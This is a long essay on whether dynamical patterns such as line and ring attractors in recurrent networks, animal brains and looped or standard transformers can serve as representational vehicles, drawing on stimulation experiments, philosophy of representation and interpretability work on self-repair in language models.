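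The procedure has also worked on networks trained on text. *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019) applies it to recurrent networks that classify reviews as positive or negative, and finds approximate line attractors across several architectures and datasets. A follow-up, *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020), used an artificial task in which "extremely" strengthened the next word and "not" reversed the meaning of the next four. The trained network added up sentiment along one direction, where activity barely decayed. Activity along other directions decayed faster and was associated with the fading effects of "extremely" and "not". These faster patterns are good candidates for the short-lived vehicles that Clark had in mind.

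### Choosing which evidence to count

The best-known use of fixed-point analysis to explain brain recordings is in *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex* (Mante, Sussillo and colleagues, 2013). Monkeys watched a patch of moving red and green dots. Depending on a cue, they had to report either the main direction of motion or the main colour by looking at one of two targets. Many of the neurons recorded in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, responded to a mixture of motion, colour, context and choice.

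Evidence about both colour and motion showed up in this area's population activity in both contexts, so the irrelevant evidence was not blocked before it got there. To see why it still had little effect on the choice, the researchers trained a recurrent network on a similar task and analysed its slow points. In each context, the network had an approximate line attractor, with one choice towards each end. Relevant evidence moved the activity along the line, where the effect stayed, whereas irrelevant evidence pushed the activity off the line, and it then returned to about where it had been.

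A made-up version with three patterns shows how this works. The variables m and k are the activity along the patterns driven by motion and colour, and c is the position along the line. M and K are the incoming motion and colour evidence.

dm/dt = −m + M

dk/dt = −k + K

dc/dt = am + bk

In the motion context, a is 1 and b is 0, and in the colour context, a is 0 and b is 1. Suppose a brief display raises m to 0.3 and lowers k to −0.5. Both then fade in the same way in either context. But c ends at 0.3 in the motion context and −0.5 in the colour context, and these two values lead to opposite choices.

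The researchers called (1, a, b) the selection vector. Its dot product with any displacement of (c, m, k) gives the lasting change in c. Like the mixture x + 9y in the unequal pair, it determines how much each input counts. In the motion context, the vector is (1, 1, 0), so colour has no lasting effect. In the trained network, the context signal changes the selection vector without changing any weights. It moves units to steeper or flatter parts of their response curves, which alters how strongly they pass on small changes. The nonlinearity that makes the simple picture of sums and differences fail therefore also lets one set of connections follow two rules.

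In this account, the position along the line carries the accumulated evidence and guides the choice. The selection vector describes how the network responds to a state of activity, and is not itself such a state. The context signal sets the selection vector, which may be better understood as part of how the network uses evidence than as another representation.

The trained network shows that the selection-vector mechanism is possible and that training can produce it, but it is less certain that monkeys' brains use it. In *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani (2024) fitted linear models directly to the monkeys' neural responses. A model in which the recurrent dynamics changed with context fitted well, and it relied on the kind of temporary growth seen in the unequal pair. But a model in which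 the inputs changed subtly with context fitted equally well. Both kinds of evidence appear in the recordings, which rules out a complete block on the irrelevant one, but not a small change in how it arrives. A small change may be enough, since only the part of an input that feeds a slow direction has a lasting effect. *Elucidating the selection mechanisms in context-dependent computation through low-rank neural network modeling* also reports, citing later work with rats, that existing recordings aren't enough to distinguish the two mechanisms.

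### Whether too many patterns would count

Clark allows vehicles to be dynamical patterns of "just about any conceivable kind". A critic could object that this makes representations too easy to find. The state of a recurrent network depends on its earlier inputs, so for almost any fact about those inputs, an inventive enough analyst could define a pattern that varies with it. For example, five time units after a pulse to x, the two units with w at 0.9 differ by about 0.00007. An observer with perfect instruments could still tell from this difference which unit received the pulse, but any realistic amount of noise would hide the difference from the rest of the network.

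The objection is right that carrying information is an even weaker requirement for patterns than for single units. One answer is to use the dynamics to choose candidate patterns before asking what they represent. Fixed-point analysis does this by searching for slow points without using the content that the analyst hopes to find. Some of the candidates it finds have no apparent role. In the network with three memories, Sussillo and Barak saw no obvious use for two of the 26 fixed points, each of which had four unstable directions.

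Even real attractors can be irrelevant to the task. *Implementing Inductive bias for different navigation tasks through diverse RNN attractors* (2020) studied networks trained to navigate and let their activity settle for increasingly long periods. After about 25 extra steps, the network's position became harder to decode from the activity. The activity was still approaching fixed points, but these no longer mattered for navigation. Training on short episodes doesn't require a network to keep information for longer than an episode lasts, so the states where it would eventually settle can be a poor guide to what it uses.

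To answer the objection for a particular pattern, researchers would need to show that the pattern tracks the same content on new inputs and that differences in it change what the network does later. The second requirement excludes the tiny difference between the two units unless something downstream responds to it. For brains, the strongest evidence would come from experiments that push activity along the pattern and compare the effect with that of an equally large push in another direction.

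### Whether the pattern does a representational job

A pattern might pass these tests and still not count as a representation. In *Demands on a representational theory*, the opening chapter of his book *Representation Reconsidered*, William Ramsey argues that a theory that posits representations must explain how their role in the system makes them representations. He calls this the job description challenge. If a biologist called a structure a pump but said only that it absorbs a chemical, readers would rightly object that this describes a sponge. Similarly, a state that only passes on a causal influence is a relay, and calling it a representation adds nothing to the explanation.

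Ramsey separates this challenge from the question of what gives a state its content. A compass needle can be about north because its position depends on north, but someone could fully understand that dependence without knowing how people use a compass to find their way. Decoding motion from a population's activity is like establishing that the needle depends on north. It leaves open whether the activity has a comparable use inside the brain, where there is no person to read it.

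He thinks that theories that treat the mind as a symbol-manipulating computer can often meet the challenge, because the inner structures they describe work like parts of a map or model, but that most newer theories, including those based on neural networks, can't. Dynamical patterns are an obvious target for this criticism. A sceptic could say that the task with the dots involves an ordinary chain of causes, in which evidence pushes the activity along a line and the activity pushes the eyes towards a target.

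The line attractor does more than an ordinary relay, however. Its state depends on evidence that is no longer present, so at least briefly it stands in for something absent. Ideally, different sequences with the same total leave it in the same place, and new evidence moves it on from there. Positions on the line correspond to totals and movements to additions, as on an abacus. This comes close to the kind of inner model that Ramsey accepts. It also explains why, if noise pushes the activity along the line, the animal should choose as if it had seen evidence that was never there.

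A sceptic could fairly object that accumulation is not sufficient for representation, since the water level in a bath also keeps a running total of what has flowed in, and no one thinks that the water represents it. The case for a representation would be stronger if the network used the same total in several ways, for instance in selecting a target, setting when to stop waiting for evidence and estimating confidence. It would then make sense to say that these processes use a record of the evidence, because that single content would explain what they have in common. Ramsey himself accepts that whether a role is representational is partly a judgement call. The position along the line in the trained network qualifies as a representation by the weaker standard of information plus use. Use is harder to establish in the monkeys, because the recordings show that the activity accompanies the choice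 but not that it causes it.

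## Testing dynamical patterns in brains

Researchers can fit a smooth line through almost any brain recording in which activity changes slowly. The line summarises where the activity went. Researchers who call it a line attractor are also making a claim about how the activity would respond if it were pushed off the line or along it.

A made-up pair of brain areas shows why recordings alone can't settle this. Let x be the activity of an area, and s and p the inputs:

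Area 1: dx/dt = −x + s

Area 2: dx/dt = p

Suppose that x rises steadily by 0.1 per unit of time in two brain areas. Area 1 receives an input of 0.1t + 0.1 at time t and only follows a total that some other area has already computed. Area 2 receives a constant input of 0.1 and adds it up, as a line attractor does. Recordings of x would be identical, but a brief stimulation that adds 1 to x would distinguish the areas. Three time units later, about 0.05 of the addition would remain in area 1 and all of it in area 2.

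Experimenters can now do something close to this in living animals. They give neurons one protein that makes the cells fire when a laser hits them and another that glows when the cells are active. This lets experimenters activate chosen cells and watch the rest.

### Overwriting a fly's sense of direction

Fruit flies have a ring-shaped structure in the middle of the brain, where "compass" neurons form a single bump of activity. As the fly turns, the bump moves round the ring. Theorists had long proposed that animals keep track of their heading with a ring attractor, which is a line attractor whose ends join up. Earlier recordings from flies had shown several signs of a ring attractor, which Kakaria and de Bivort (2017) list in *Ring Attractor Dynamics Emerge from a Spiking Model of the Entire Protocerebral Bridge*. For example, the bump persists without a stimulus, and it locks onto one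 of two competing stimuli. But the compass neurons might show all these signs while merely copying a ring attractor elsewhere in the brain.

Kim, Rouault and colleagues (2017), in *Ring attractor dynamics in the Drosophila central brain*, tested this by creating a false heading signal in the ring. Tethered flies flew in place in a virtual-reality arena. When the researchers shone a laser on another part of the ring, a second bump grew there and the original faded. After they turned the laser off, the new bump settled at about the strength of a natural one, then stayed in place for several seconds or drifted slowly.

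In darkness, the bump drifted gradually and mostly to nearby positions, as a ring attractor predicts. This is evidence against a simpler winner-take-all circuit, which could also have produced a single bump. In that circuit, the neurons suppress one another until only the strongest group is active, but neighbouring positions are not linked, so the bump should sometimes vanish and reappear far away.

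Kim and colleagues also used the laser to test two ring attractor models with different wiring. In one, every neuron influences neurons all round the ring, and the bump needs a stronger input to jump farther. In the other, excitation reaches only near neighbours, and the bump needs the same input for any distance. These predictions could not have been derived from a curve fitted to the recordings. The laser power that made the bump jump did not differ significantly between jumps of 90 and 180 degrees, which favours the second model.

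Different wiring can also support the same pattern. Pisokas, Heinze and Webb (2020), in *The head direction circuit of two insect species*, modelled the corresponding circuits in flies and locusts and found that both can work as ring attractors. The fly's circuit responds faster to turns, while the locust's tolerates more noise. This supports Clark's suggestion that the vehicle may be the pattern rather than a particular set of connections, although the connections still affect how well the pattern works.

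The neurons clearly help to maintain the bump, but the experiment doesn't show that the fly steers by it. Creating a false bump didn't significantly disturb the fly's behaviour. In darkness, the bump also seldom followed the tethered fly's attempts to turn, perhaps because the tether removed the normal sensations of turning.

### Pushing a mouse's brain along a line

The mouse hypothalamus, a region deep in the brain, contains a group of neurons involved in aggression. Nair, Karigo and colleagues (2023), in *An approximate line attractor in the hypothalamus encodes an aggressive state*, fitted a dynamical model to recordings from this group. Vinograd, Nair and colleagues (2024), in *Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state*, then tested whether the line attractor was real. Their method required holding the mouse's head still, which prevented it from fighting. But mostly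 the same cells become active when a male mouse watches other mice fight, so the researchers had the mice watch fights instead.

In nine mice, the fitted model had one slow dimension, along the supposed line, and one fast dimension at right angles to it. The researchers removed the fighting mice, then used the laser on the five cells that contributed most to one dimension or the other. The light came in two-second bursts, 20 seconds apart.

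| Cells stimulated | Mice | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Five from the slow dimension | 8 | Activity rose with successive bursts and decayed slowly, without returning to its starting level between them |
| Five from the fast dimension | 7 | Activity left the line during each burst and then returned close to where it had been |

In the most telling trial, the researchers first moved the activity along the line, then pushed it off. The activity returned to its new position rather than to the original resting state. This is hard to explain if the hypothalamus has a single resting state and the line is merely the path that activity takes to reach it. Stimulating randomly chosen cells that belonged to neither dimension had no such effect.

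Each cell might have stored the stimulation by itself, in which case the memory wouldn't belong to the network. To check this, Vinograd and colleagues excluded the cells they had targeted, and any within 50 micrometres of them, from the analysis. The remaining slow-dimension cells still accumulated activity. Stimulating one slow-dimension cell at a time also raised activity in others, and about 36% of the pairs passed the researchers' threshold for a functional connection. In mice with stronger connections among these cells, activity along the line decayed more slowly (r² = 0.87), though this correlation comes from only eight animals. Connection strength did not predict how fast activity rose while the mice watched a fight, so the rise may depend on input from elsewhere, even if the memory depends on local connections.

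In the earlier pair of units, the length of the memory depended heavily on w, the strength of the mutual connection. The mouse lines had time constants of roughly 50 to 200 seconds. If the signals between cells lasted 0.1 seconds, w would have to be between 0.998 and 0.9995, and a change of a fraction of a percent could ruin the memory. If they lasted 20 seconds, any w between 0.6 and 0.9 would work. This is only a rough analogy, but the study's more detailed simulations support it. Networks with fast signals couldn't reproduce the results at the measured density of connections, while networks with signals lasting about 20 seconds could. The study suggests that slow-acting chemical messengers may carry these signals.

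*Encoding of female mating dynamics by a hypothalamic line attractor* describes an approximate line attractor that appears and disappears with the oestrus cycle. It is found in cells of the female hypothalamus that control how receptive the animal is to mating. If the attractor is a vehicle, it is one of the temporary kind that Clark allowed for.

As with the fly, the behavioural evidence is weaker. Stimulating the cells in the male mice did not visibly change their behaviour, but the mice had their heads clamped and no opponent, so they had few ways to show aggression. The researchers could decode both watching and taking part in attacks from the same slow signal, and reactivating cells in this region that were active while a mouse watched a fight can provoke real attacks. It is reasonable to think that position on the line has something to do with aggression, but it is less certain whether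 it represents the intensity of an aggressive state or something that usually accompanies one.

### Asking monkeys to reverse their own activity

In another kind of test, the animal itself tries to change its neural activity. In *Dynamical constraints on neural population activity* (2025), Emily Oby, Aaron Batista, Byron Yu and colleagues recorded from the motor cortex of monkeys through a brain-computer interface, which turns neural activity into a signal that the animal can see and try to control. The researchers first observed the order in which the activity naturally passed through its states, then challenged the monkeys to produce a different order, including the natural one in reverse. The monkeys couldn't do it, even though, according to Carnegie Mellon University, they had visual feedback on how to do it and were offered a reward for succeeding.

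Reversing the sequence is especially hard if the circuit itself drives it. Suppose the recurrent connections move the activity at a velocity F in a given state. To move it at −F, some other input must supply −2F at every point on the path, half to cancel F and half to drive the activity backwards. If the sequence were only a habit, or a by-product of the movement the monkey usually made, the input would not have to overcome this drive.

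The failure is therefore good evidence of a constraint, but it doesn't show how permanent the constraint is. Orsborn (2025), in *Neural populations are dynamic but constrained*, says the failure shows that the patterns can't change rapidly, and compares it to the plateau people reach when practising a tennis serve. Longer training might still reshape the connections.

It also doesn't show that the constraint lies within the motor cortex. *Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller* reports that when a sudden load displaced monkeys' arms, activity followed rotating paths in both the motor cortex and the somatosensory cortex, which receives signals from the body. Loops that run through the body or other brain areas might therefore help produce such sequences.

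The monkey experiment supports the claim that the dynamics are real, but showing that they represent something would require a separate argument. A process can be constrained without representing anything, as when water follows a riverbed because it can't easily flow uphill. Similarly, activity in motor cortex might move through a fixed sequence because that sequence produces reliable commands for the muscles, without any state in it standing for a feature of the movement.

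### Cells that take part in several patterns

Many neurons respond to combinations of things, a property neuroscientists call mixed selectivity. Facchin collects examples in *Neural Representations Unobserved*. Neurons in a visual area known for responding to motion also respond to the position, size, speed and depth of what is moving. "Place cells" in the hippocampus, which fire when a rat is in a certain spot, also respond to odours, touch and the timing of events.

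Mixing may be useful, because a unit that responds to a combination of features makes a new distinction available to later units in a single step. In the earlier made-up network, unit 1 held colour plus shape and unit 2 held colour minus shape. Suppose that the network must now respond to red squares and blue circles but not to the other two objects. No weighted sum of the two units can do this, because for any weights, the results for the two targets add up to the same total as the results for the other two objects. But if the network also has a unit 3 that is 1 for red squares and 0 otherwise, then four times unit 3 minus unit 1 gives 2 for both targets and 0 for the others.

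A pattern across many cells can have a role even when the cells have mixed selectivity, since the sum of units 1 and 2 still gives the colour. But mixed selectivity makes the pattern harder to test, because stimulating unit 1 alone changes both the colour and shape signals. To increase the colour signal alone, an experimenter must raise the activity of both units by the same amount. In a real population, this could mean controlling hundreds of cells in the right proportions.

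The fly and mouse experiments avoided most of this difficulty. Each part of the fly's ring corresponds to one range of headings, and in the mouse different cells contributed most to the slow and fast dimensions. The prefrontal cortex of the monkeys that judged moving dots would be much harder to divide. So the best causal evidence for dynamical patterns comes from circuits that are unusually easy to divide, and it may not generalize to the rest of the brain.

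### How fitted models go wrong

Without such experiments, researchers must infer the circuit from the activity, and that inference is unreliable when cells strongly influence each other. For example, a made-up network has three cells, A, B and C. A and B excite each other with strength w, as do B and C, but A and C are not connected. Each cell's activity decays at a rate of 1, and each cell receives independent noise. The table gives the resulting correlations and the time constant of the network's slowest pattern.

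| w | Correlation of A and B (connected) | Correlation of A and C (unconnected) | Slowest time constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 1.4 |
| 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 6.6 |
| 0.7 | 0.98 | 0.96 | about 100 |

Correlations are a fair guide to the wiring when connections are weak. When connections are strong, two cells A and C that are each connected to B, but not to each other, are almost as correlated as a connected pair. Strong connections also give the network a long memory, so correlation is least informative about wiring in the circuits most likely to contain line attractors. An analyst can control for B and discover that A and C are not connected, but only if B was recorded. Otherwise, the correlation between A and C looks just as it would if they were connected.

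Leaving cells out of a recording can even create the appearance of an attractor. Suppose a recorded cell R receives input from a row of 20 unrecorded cells, and each cell in the row excites only the next one along. Every cell loses activity at a rate of 1, no activity travels backwards, and the only state that persists is complete rest. A brief pulse to the first cell starts a wave along the row. As the wave travels, R's activity rises to about 1, stays within 1% of that level from time 5 to time 10, and falls to about 0.04 by time 30. A researcher who fitted a model to the plateau would naturally conclude that R sustains its own activity. Pulsing R directly would expose the mistake, since less than 1% of the pulse's effect would remain after five time units.

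*Latent computing by biological neural networks* (2025) makes a related theoretical argument that recordings from a few thousand neurons may be enough to decode what a network represents at a given moment, while predicting its activity over several seconds may require recordings from millions. Good decoding is therefore weak evidence that a fitted model has the right dynamics.

The stimulation experiments make this error much less likely but don't rule it out. In the mouse, shining light on a few cells left a lasting change in others, so the stimulated cells must be able to start whatever holds the activity. But part of the loop could still run through neurons that nobody recorded. Kim and colleagues rightly claim only that the fly's compass neurons are a key component of the ring attractor, in a system that probably includes other types of cell.

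### Whether anyone has observed a map in the brain

Facchin argues that nobody has yet observed a structural representation in neural activity, meaning a vehicle that works like a map. His target is a group of philosophers who think that cognitive neuroscience explains behaviour by describing physical mechanisms, and that representations can be working parts of those mechanisms because their physical structure mirrors what they represent. He adopts a standard definition with four conditions:

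1. Each relevant part of the vehicle corresponds to one part of the target, and a relation among the vehicle's parts mirrors a relation among the target's parts, as "above" on a map mirrors "north of".
2. This similarity guides action, so that a closer match makes success more likely.
3. It can guide action even when the target isn't influencing the vehicle.
4. The system can detect errors in it.

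He then argues that a single neuron's response has no obvious parts that could stand for parts of anything. The body maps in the cortex do have parts, but he doubts that their layout guides action. He cites an experiment that connected infrared sensors to the body map in rats' brains. The rats eventually learned the task equally well whether or not the connections followed the layout, although following it sped up learning. Mixed selectivity also breaks the one-to-one correspondence, because a neuron that responds to several things is like a dot on a map that stands for both Paris and Rome.

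That leaves activation spaces, in which similar stimuli often do produce similar activity. Facchin accepts that the set of possible states can mirror a set of things in the world, but points out that a brain region is in only one of these states at a time. States that never exist together can't be parts of one physical object, so the space as a whole isn't a vehicle.

The fly's ring is a better candidate than his body maps. Its neurons all exist at once, and neighbouring neurons correspond to neighbouring headings. Excitation between neighbours, rather than physical closeness, is the relevant relation, and it determines how the bump moves. The correspondence is blurred, since a bump covers about 90 degrees of the ring, but this is a less serious fault than using one dot on a map for two distant cities.

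The bump still doesn't clearly satisfy the definition. It persists in darkness, which partly meets the third condition, but the second and third conditions both require the bump to guide action, and the false bumps produced no clear change in behaviour. The mouse's line fits the definition less well, because the activity occupies one point on the line at a time, and that point has no parts that could stand for parts of an aggressive state. So Facchin could accept every result of the stimulation experiments and keep his conclusion.

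That conclusion is narrower than it sounds, because Facchin allows that a state might get its content from its place in a set of states that mirrors a set of targets. He calls such states "carriers of structural contents" and doesn't deny that brains contain them. For example, a clock hand is in only one position at a time, but its possible positions mirror the hours, and a mechanism can use its current position to ring a bell. The positions are also physically connected, since the gears determine which one comes next. In the fly and the mouse, stimulation revealed similar physical facts about how one state leads to another. A pattern could therefore have a representational role, by the standard of information plus use, without being a map in Facchin's sense.

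Another doubt is whether the content helps explain anything. The philosopher Frances Egan holds that the mathematical function a system computes and what its states reliably vary with are enough to explain its success, and that content is a gloss for human readers. The equations of a ring attractor describe how the bump moves whether or not it stands for a heading. In *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, Heemskerk (2025) accepts Egan's demand that content must make a difference to the system itself, and takes this to mean that changing the content should change how the system does its task or how well it does it. He argues that research on face recognition meets this demand. The corresponding experiment in the fly would shift the bump by a known angle while the fly steers towards a goal, then measure whether the fly turns by the same angle to correct an error that exists only in the ring.

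## Locating reciprocal influence in trained language models

The objection to dividing a system into parts assumes that the parts continuously change one another. This is true of brains and of the small recurrent networks in the earlier examples, but not of a standard transformer, at least while it processes a single piece of text.

### One pass through a transformer

Suppose a model with 30 layers reads "The capital of France is", with each word as one token. It computes a state for every word at layer 1, then at layer 2, and so on. The state for "France" at layer 10 depends on the layer 9 states for "France" and the three words before it. It can't depend on layer 11, which the model hasn't computed yet. It also can't depend on "is", because attention in these models draws only on the current token and earlier ones. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) uses both restrictions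 to treat a language model as a causal graph in which every arrow points forwards.

So if one state in a pass affects another, the second can't affect the first. If an analyst listed the states in the order the model computes them and tabulated how strongly each affects the rest, as in the earlier table of cubicles, every entry on one side of the diagonal would be zero. This rules out a rhythm like that of the two oscillating neurons. Attribution graphs, which trace how parts of a model affect other parts on a given input, also rely on this lack of loops.

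The objection's first premise is therefore false of a single pass, so the objection in its original form doesn't apply there. A pass may still be hard to divide into parts, because a unit in a late layer can depend on a complicated combination of thousands of earlier units. But that difficulty isn't a consequence of reciprocal influence, so it needs its own argument.

Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, treats the layers as steps in time and the tokens as particles that act on one another. The comparison is limited because each layer has its own weights and the process stops after 6 to about 100 steps, so activity has no long run in which to settle into an attractor.

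### Feedback through text and environments

To write more than one token, a model adds the token it has just chosen to the text and runs again. This creates a loop through which the top layer can affect the bottom layer one token later. The loop is narrow because each choice from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens carries at most about 17 bits, and the states for earlier tokens do not change. The exchange also proceeds in turns, like the version of the radio example that Clark thought an analyst could divide into inputs and outputs. An analyst can stop after any token, hold the text fixed and study the next pass by itself.

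Some patterns develop only over many passes, as when a model sometimes gets stuck repeating a phrase. Farid found that in GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of small language models, the gap between the repeated token's score and the next-highest score grows as the repetitions accumulate, then levels off. The chance of escaping the loop at each step depends on this gap and on how much randomness the user allows in the choice of tokens. Explaining the repetition therefore requires both the model and the growing text, but an analyst can still consider one pass at a time. Farid also cautions that the text never returns to an earlier state, because it keeps getting longer. Calling the repetition an attractor therefore makes sense only for the most recent tokens.

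Other researchers feed a model's whole output back in as input. *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when models repeatedly paraphrase a text, each time starting from the previous paraphrase, the wording tends to settle into a short cycle. Tacheny (2025), in *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, found that repeated paraphrasing made successive texts converge in meaning, while repeated negation produced no stable structure. Both studies tracked texts rather than activations, so they provide little evidence about which internal states have representational roles.

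An agent, meaning a model that can take actions such as running commands, also receives feedback from its environment. This feedback usually arrives as more text, so the exchange again proceeds in turns. A researcher can study the model's side by replaying a saved transcript. Finding out what would have happened after a different action is harder, because the researcher must also rerun the environment.

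### Models that reuse their layers

Looped language models, or recurrent-depth models, run the same block of layers several times for each token. If the block contains layers A and B, A affects B on each loop, and B affects A on the next. This is reciprocal influence between internal parts, although it happens in steps and stays within one token position. Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* that the states of earlier tokens act on the current token as an external input, and that the current token can't affect them.

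Because such a model applies the same rule repeatedly, researchers can ask whether its state settles, cycles or drifts. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025) reported that in a looped model called Huginn, the states for many tokens approached a fixed point. On harder questions, some states orbited and others drifted in one direction. The same patterns appeared whatever random state the model started from.

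In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) compared four looped models on 256 school mathematics problems. They ran each model for 128 loops and measured how far each earlier state was from the final one. Huginn, Parcae and a version of Llama converted to looping settled quickly, while Ouro kept drifting. The researchers describe orbits and other unusual motion as rare.

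When these models settle, the state after each layer becomes the same on every loop, but these states differ from layer to layer. A block of four layers therefore repeats a cycle of four states. An analyst would see this cycle by recording the activity after every layer, but would see no change by recording it only once per loop.

The three models that settled all add the original input back in on every loop, but Ouro doesn't. To study stability more directly, Blayney and colleagues trained small versions of Parcae in which one number, ρ, controls how much of the old state carries over to the next loop. When they ran the models for more than the 16 loops used at most in training, predictions stayed about as good with ρ at 0.25, but with ρ at 1 the state kept growing and the predictions got worse. The models are about as sensitive to ρ as the made-up pair of units was to w.

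These studies use only part of Sussillo and Barak's fixed-point method. Running a model forwards leads to stable fixed points, so it would miss any saddles. Blayney and colleagues also examined linear approximations, but mainly to explain why states settle rather than to find which directions store information.

The motion's contribution to the computation is less clear. Huang and colleagues describe a test in which each token can use only the final states of earlier tokens, instead of their states from every loop. Accuracy on mathematics problems barely changed in Huginn but collapsed in Ouro at four loops. Later tokens therefore seem to need little from the path that Huginn takes to its fixed points, while Ouro's intermediate states may matter a great deal, though its accuracy could also have collapsed because it never encountered this arrangement in training. *Looped Reasoning Finishes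 Earlier Than You Think* (2026) points out that an orbit might support a computation or might be a slow leftover after everything else has settled. It also cites work in which looped transformers had the same design and task performance but their states moved in different ways. A state can settle on a wrong answer, so *Input-Conditioned Search for Efficient Test-Time Scaling of Recursive Reasoners* (2026) assesses settling and correctness separately.

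State-space models keep a running state in each layer and update it with every token. This gives them memory but not necessarily reciprocal influence. In common designs such as Mamba, each number in a layer's state fades at its own rate without mixing with the others, and higher layers can influence lower ones only through the generated text. Researchers have mostly studied trajectories in looped models, so there is little evidence about whether the states of state-space language models settle, cycle or drift. *State Stream Transformer (SST) V2* (2026) describes a different design, a transformer with a nonlinear running state in every layer. Its activity shows stable periods interrupted by abrupt changes across all layers.

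### Compensation after a part is removed

Even without loops, removing one part of a model can change what later parts do. When these changes make up for some of the loss, interpretability researchers call it self-repair. It often involves attention heads, the separate units of an attention layer.

In a made-up model, head A adds 2.0 to the score of the correct next token. Head B, in a later layer, adds 0.5, and everything else adds 1.0. When a researcher removes A, B's contribution rises by 1.4.

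| Intervention | Head A | Head B | Everything else | Score | Fall in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 3.5 | – |
| Remove A | 0 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 2.9 | 0.6 |
| Remove A and hold B at 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Remove A and B | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.5 |

Removing A while holding B at its original value recovers A's direct contribution of 2.0. In a real model, the researcher would have to hold all the other components fixed, along with the final rescaling of the activation. Heads add their outputs to a token's list of numbers, so the researcher could instead leave A in place and multiply its output by the weights the model uses to score the token.

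Simply removing A measures its total effect, which is 0.6. Both numbers are correct, but they measure different things. Someone who knew only the total effect might conclude that A does very little in the intact model. The direct contribution can also mislead, because it leaves out anything A does by supplying information to later layers.

B responds to A, but removing B would not change A. Compensation is therefore one-way, unlike the influence between the two oscillating neurons. It still makes it harder to study a model by removing one part at a time.

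McGrath and colleagues measured this in a 7-billion-parameter language model completing 1,209 factual statements. They replaced a layer's output with its output on other prompts and recorded how the later layers changed. In some cases a later attention layer contributed more to the score of the most likely token. Later blocks of ordinary units, which had been lowering that score, lowered it less. For layers in the middle of the model, these changes made up for about 70% of the drop in the score.

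Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended this to single heads and ordinary text. They define self-repair as the change in the score minus the change in the head's direct contribution, which in the made-up example is −0.6 − (−2.0) = 1.4. Repair was usually incomplete and varied so much between tokens that they doubted it had a single explanation. Part of it came from rescaling rather than from other heads or units. Before computing scores, a model divides the final list of numbers by a measure of its size. Removing a head tends to shrink the list, and the smaller divisor increases the contribution of everything that remains. If the divisor falls by 2%, a score of 10 rises by about 0.2 from rescaling alone. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling makes up for roughly 30% of a head's direct contribution on average, though they consider this figure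 only a rough indication.

More recent measurements suggest that compensation may weaken as models grow. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, used prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the model should choose "Mary" over "John". In a model with 410 million parameters, they damaged ten attention heads by rounding their weights coarsely. The heads' direct contribution to Mary's lead over John fell by 1.70, but the lead fell by only 0.54. When the direct loss was 0.5 in each model, the 410-million-parameter model compensated fully, while a 12-billion-parameter model's lead still fell by 0.38. If this holds for other tasks, removing a part to study its role will be less misleading in large models, but the evidence comes from one kind of task and from models much smaller than the leading ones.

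It is tempting to think of head B as a backup that switches on in an emergency. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that such components were opposing the removed part all along. They varied the strength, λ, of an earlier signal from 1 (normal) through 0 (absent) to −1 (reversed), and modelled each later component's contribution as a straight line:

contribution = own + γλ

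For head B, own would be 1.9 and γ would be −1.4, so B would contribute 0.5 when A's signal is at full strength and 1.2 at half strength. If B were an emergency switch, its contribution would instead stay at 0.5 until A's signal fell below some threshold.

Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 later components in four models judging whether statements were true. They fitted lines relating each component's contribution to the signal's strength, and 68 of the slopes were reliably different from zero, 52 of them negative. Lines fitted at three strengths predicted the contributions at strengths in between fairly well. The sample wasn't random, because they chose components whose output weights favoured or suppressed words about truth and falsity, and the lines held only within the signal's normal range. Even so, the results make self-repair look more like an ordinary property of the connections, which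 researchers could measure by making small changes to an intact model.

Other evidence partly supports this. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of GPT-2 Small's self-repair on the same kind of name task to two heads that normally lower the score of the name the model is about to predict. These two have less to suppress once the heads promoting that name are removed. But some other heads had no large negative effect before the removal and began to contribute only after it. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looks for backups by removing the main heads and checking which other heads then matter more. This method ranks a known backup above another head about 94% of the time. Ranking heads by how closely their activity follows that of the main heads in the intact model does almost as well.

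Later layers also counteract earlier ones in intact models. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what each layer adds to a token's list of numbers. In five of seven model families, adjacent layers' additions tended to be partly opposed, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 (−1 means exactly opposite directions). Layers further apart did not oppose each other on average. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed to match. They suggest that a layer adds candidate features and the next one removes those that don't fit. If so, an analyst who finds a direction in one layer's output should check whether it survives the next layer before assigning it a lasting role.

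## Finding candidate features in a model's activations

Anyone searching a language model for features first has to decide where to look, because one layer may remove what the previous layer added. They also have to choose what kind of part to look for and which method to use. These decisions affect the result, since a method that can only return directions will return directions even if the model uses something else.

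### Choosing a place in the model

Researchers usually search either inside a block of ordinary units or in the residual stream, the list of numbers that each token carries from layer to layer. The residual stream has fewer numbers per token than a block has units, so searching it takes less computation. It also collects the outputs of all earlier layers, so searching it may reveal a feature that several layers store jointly. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) searched the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. They chose the middle layer because they expected to find abstract features there.

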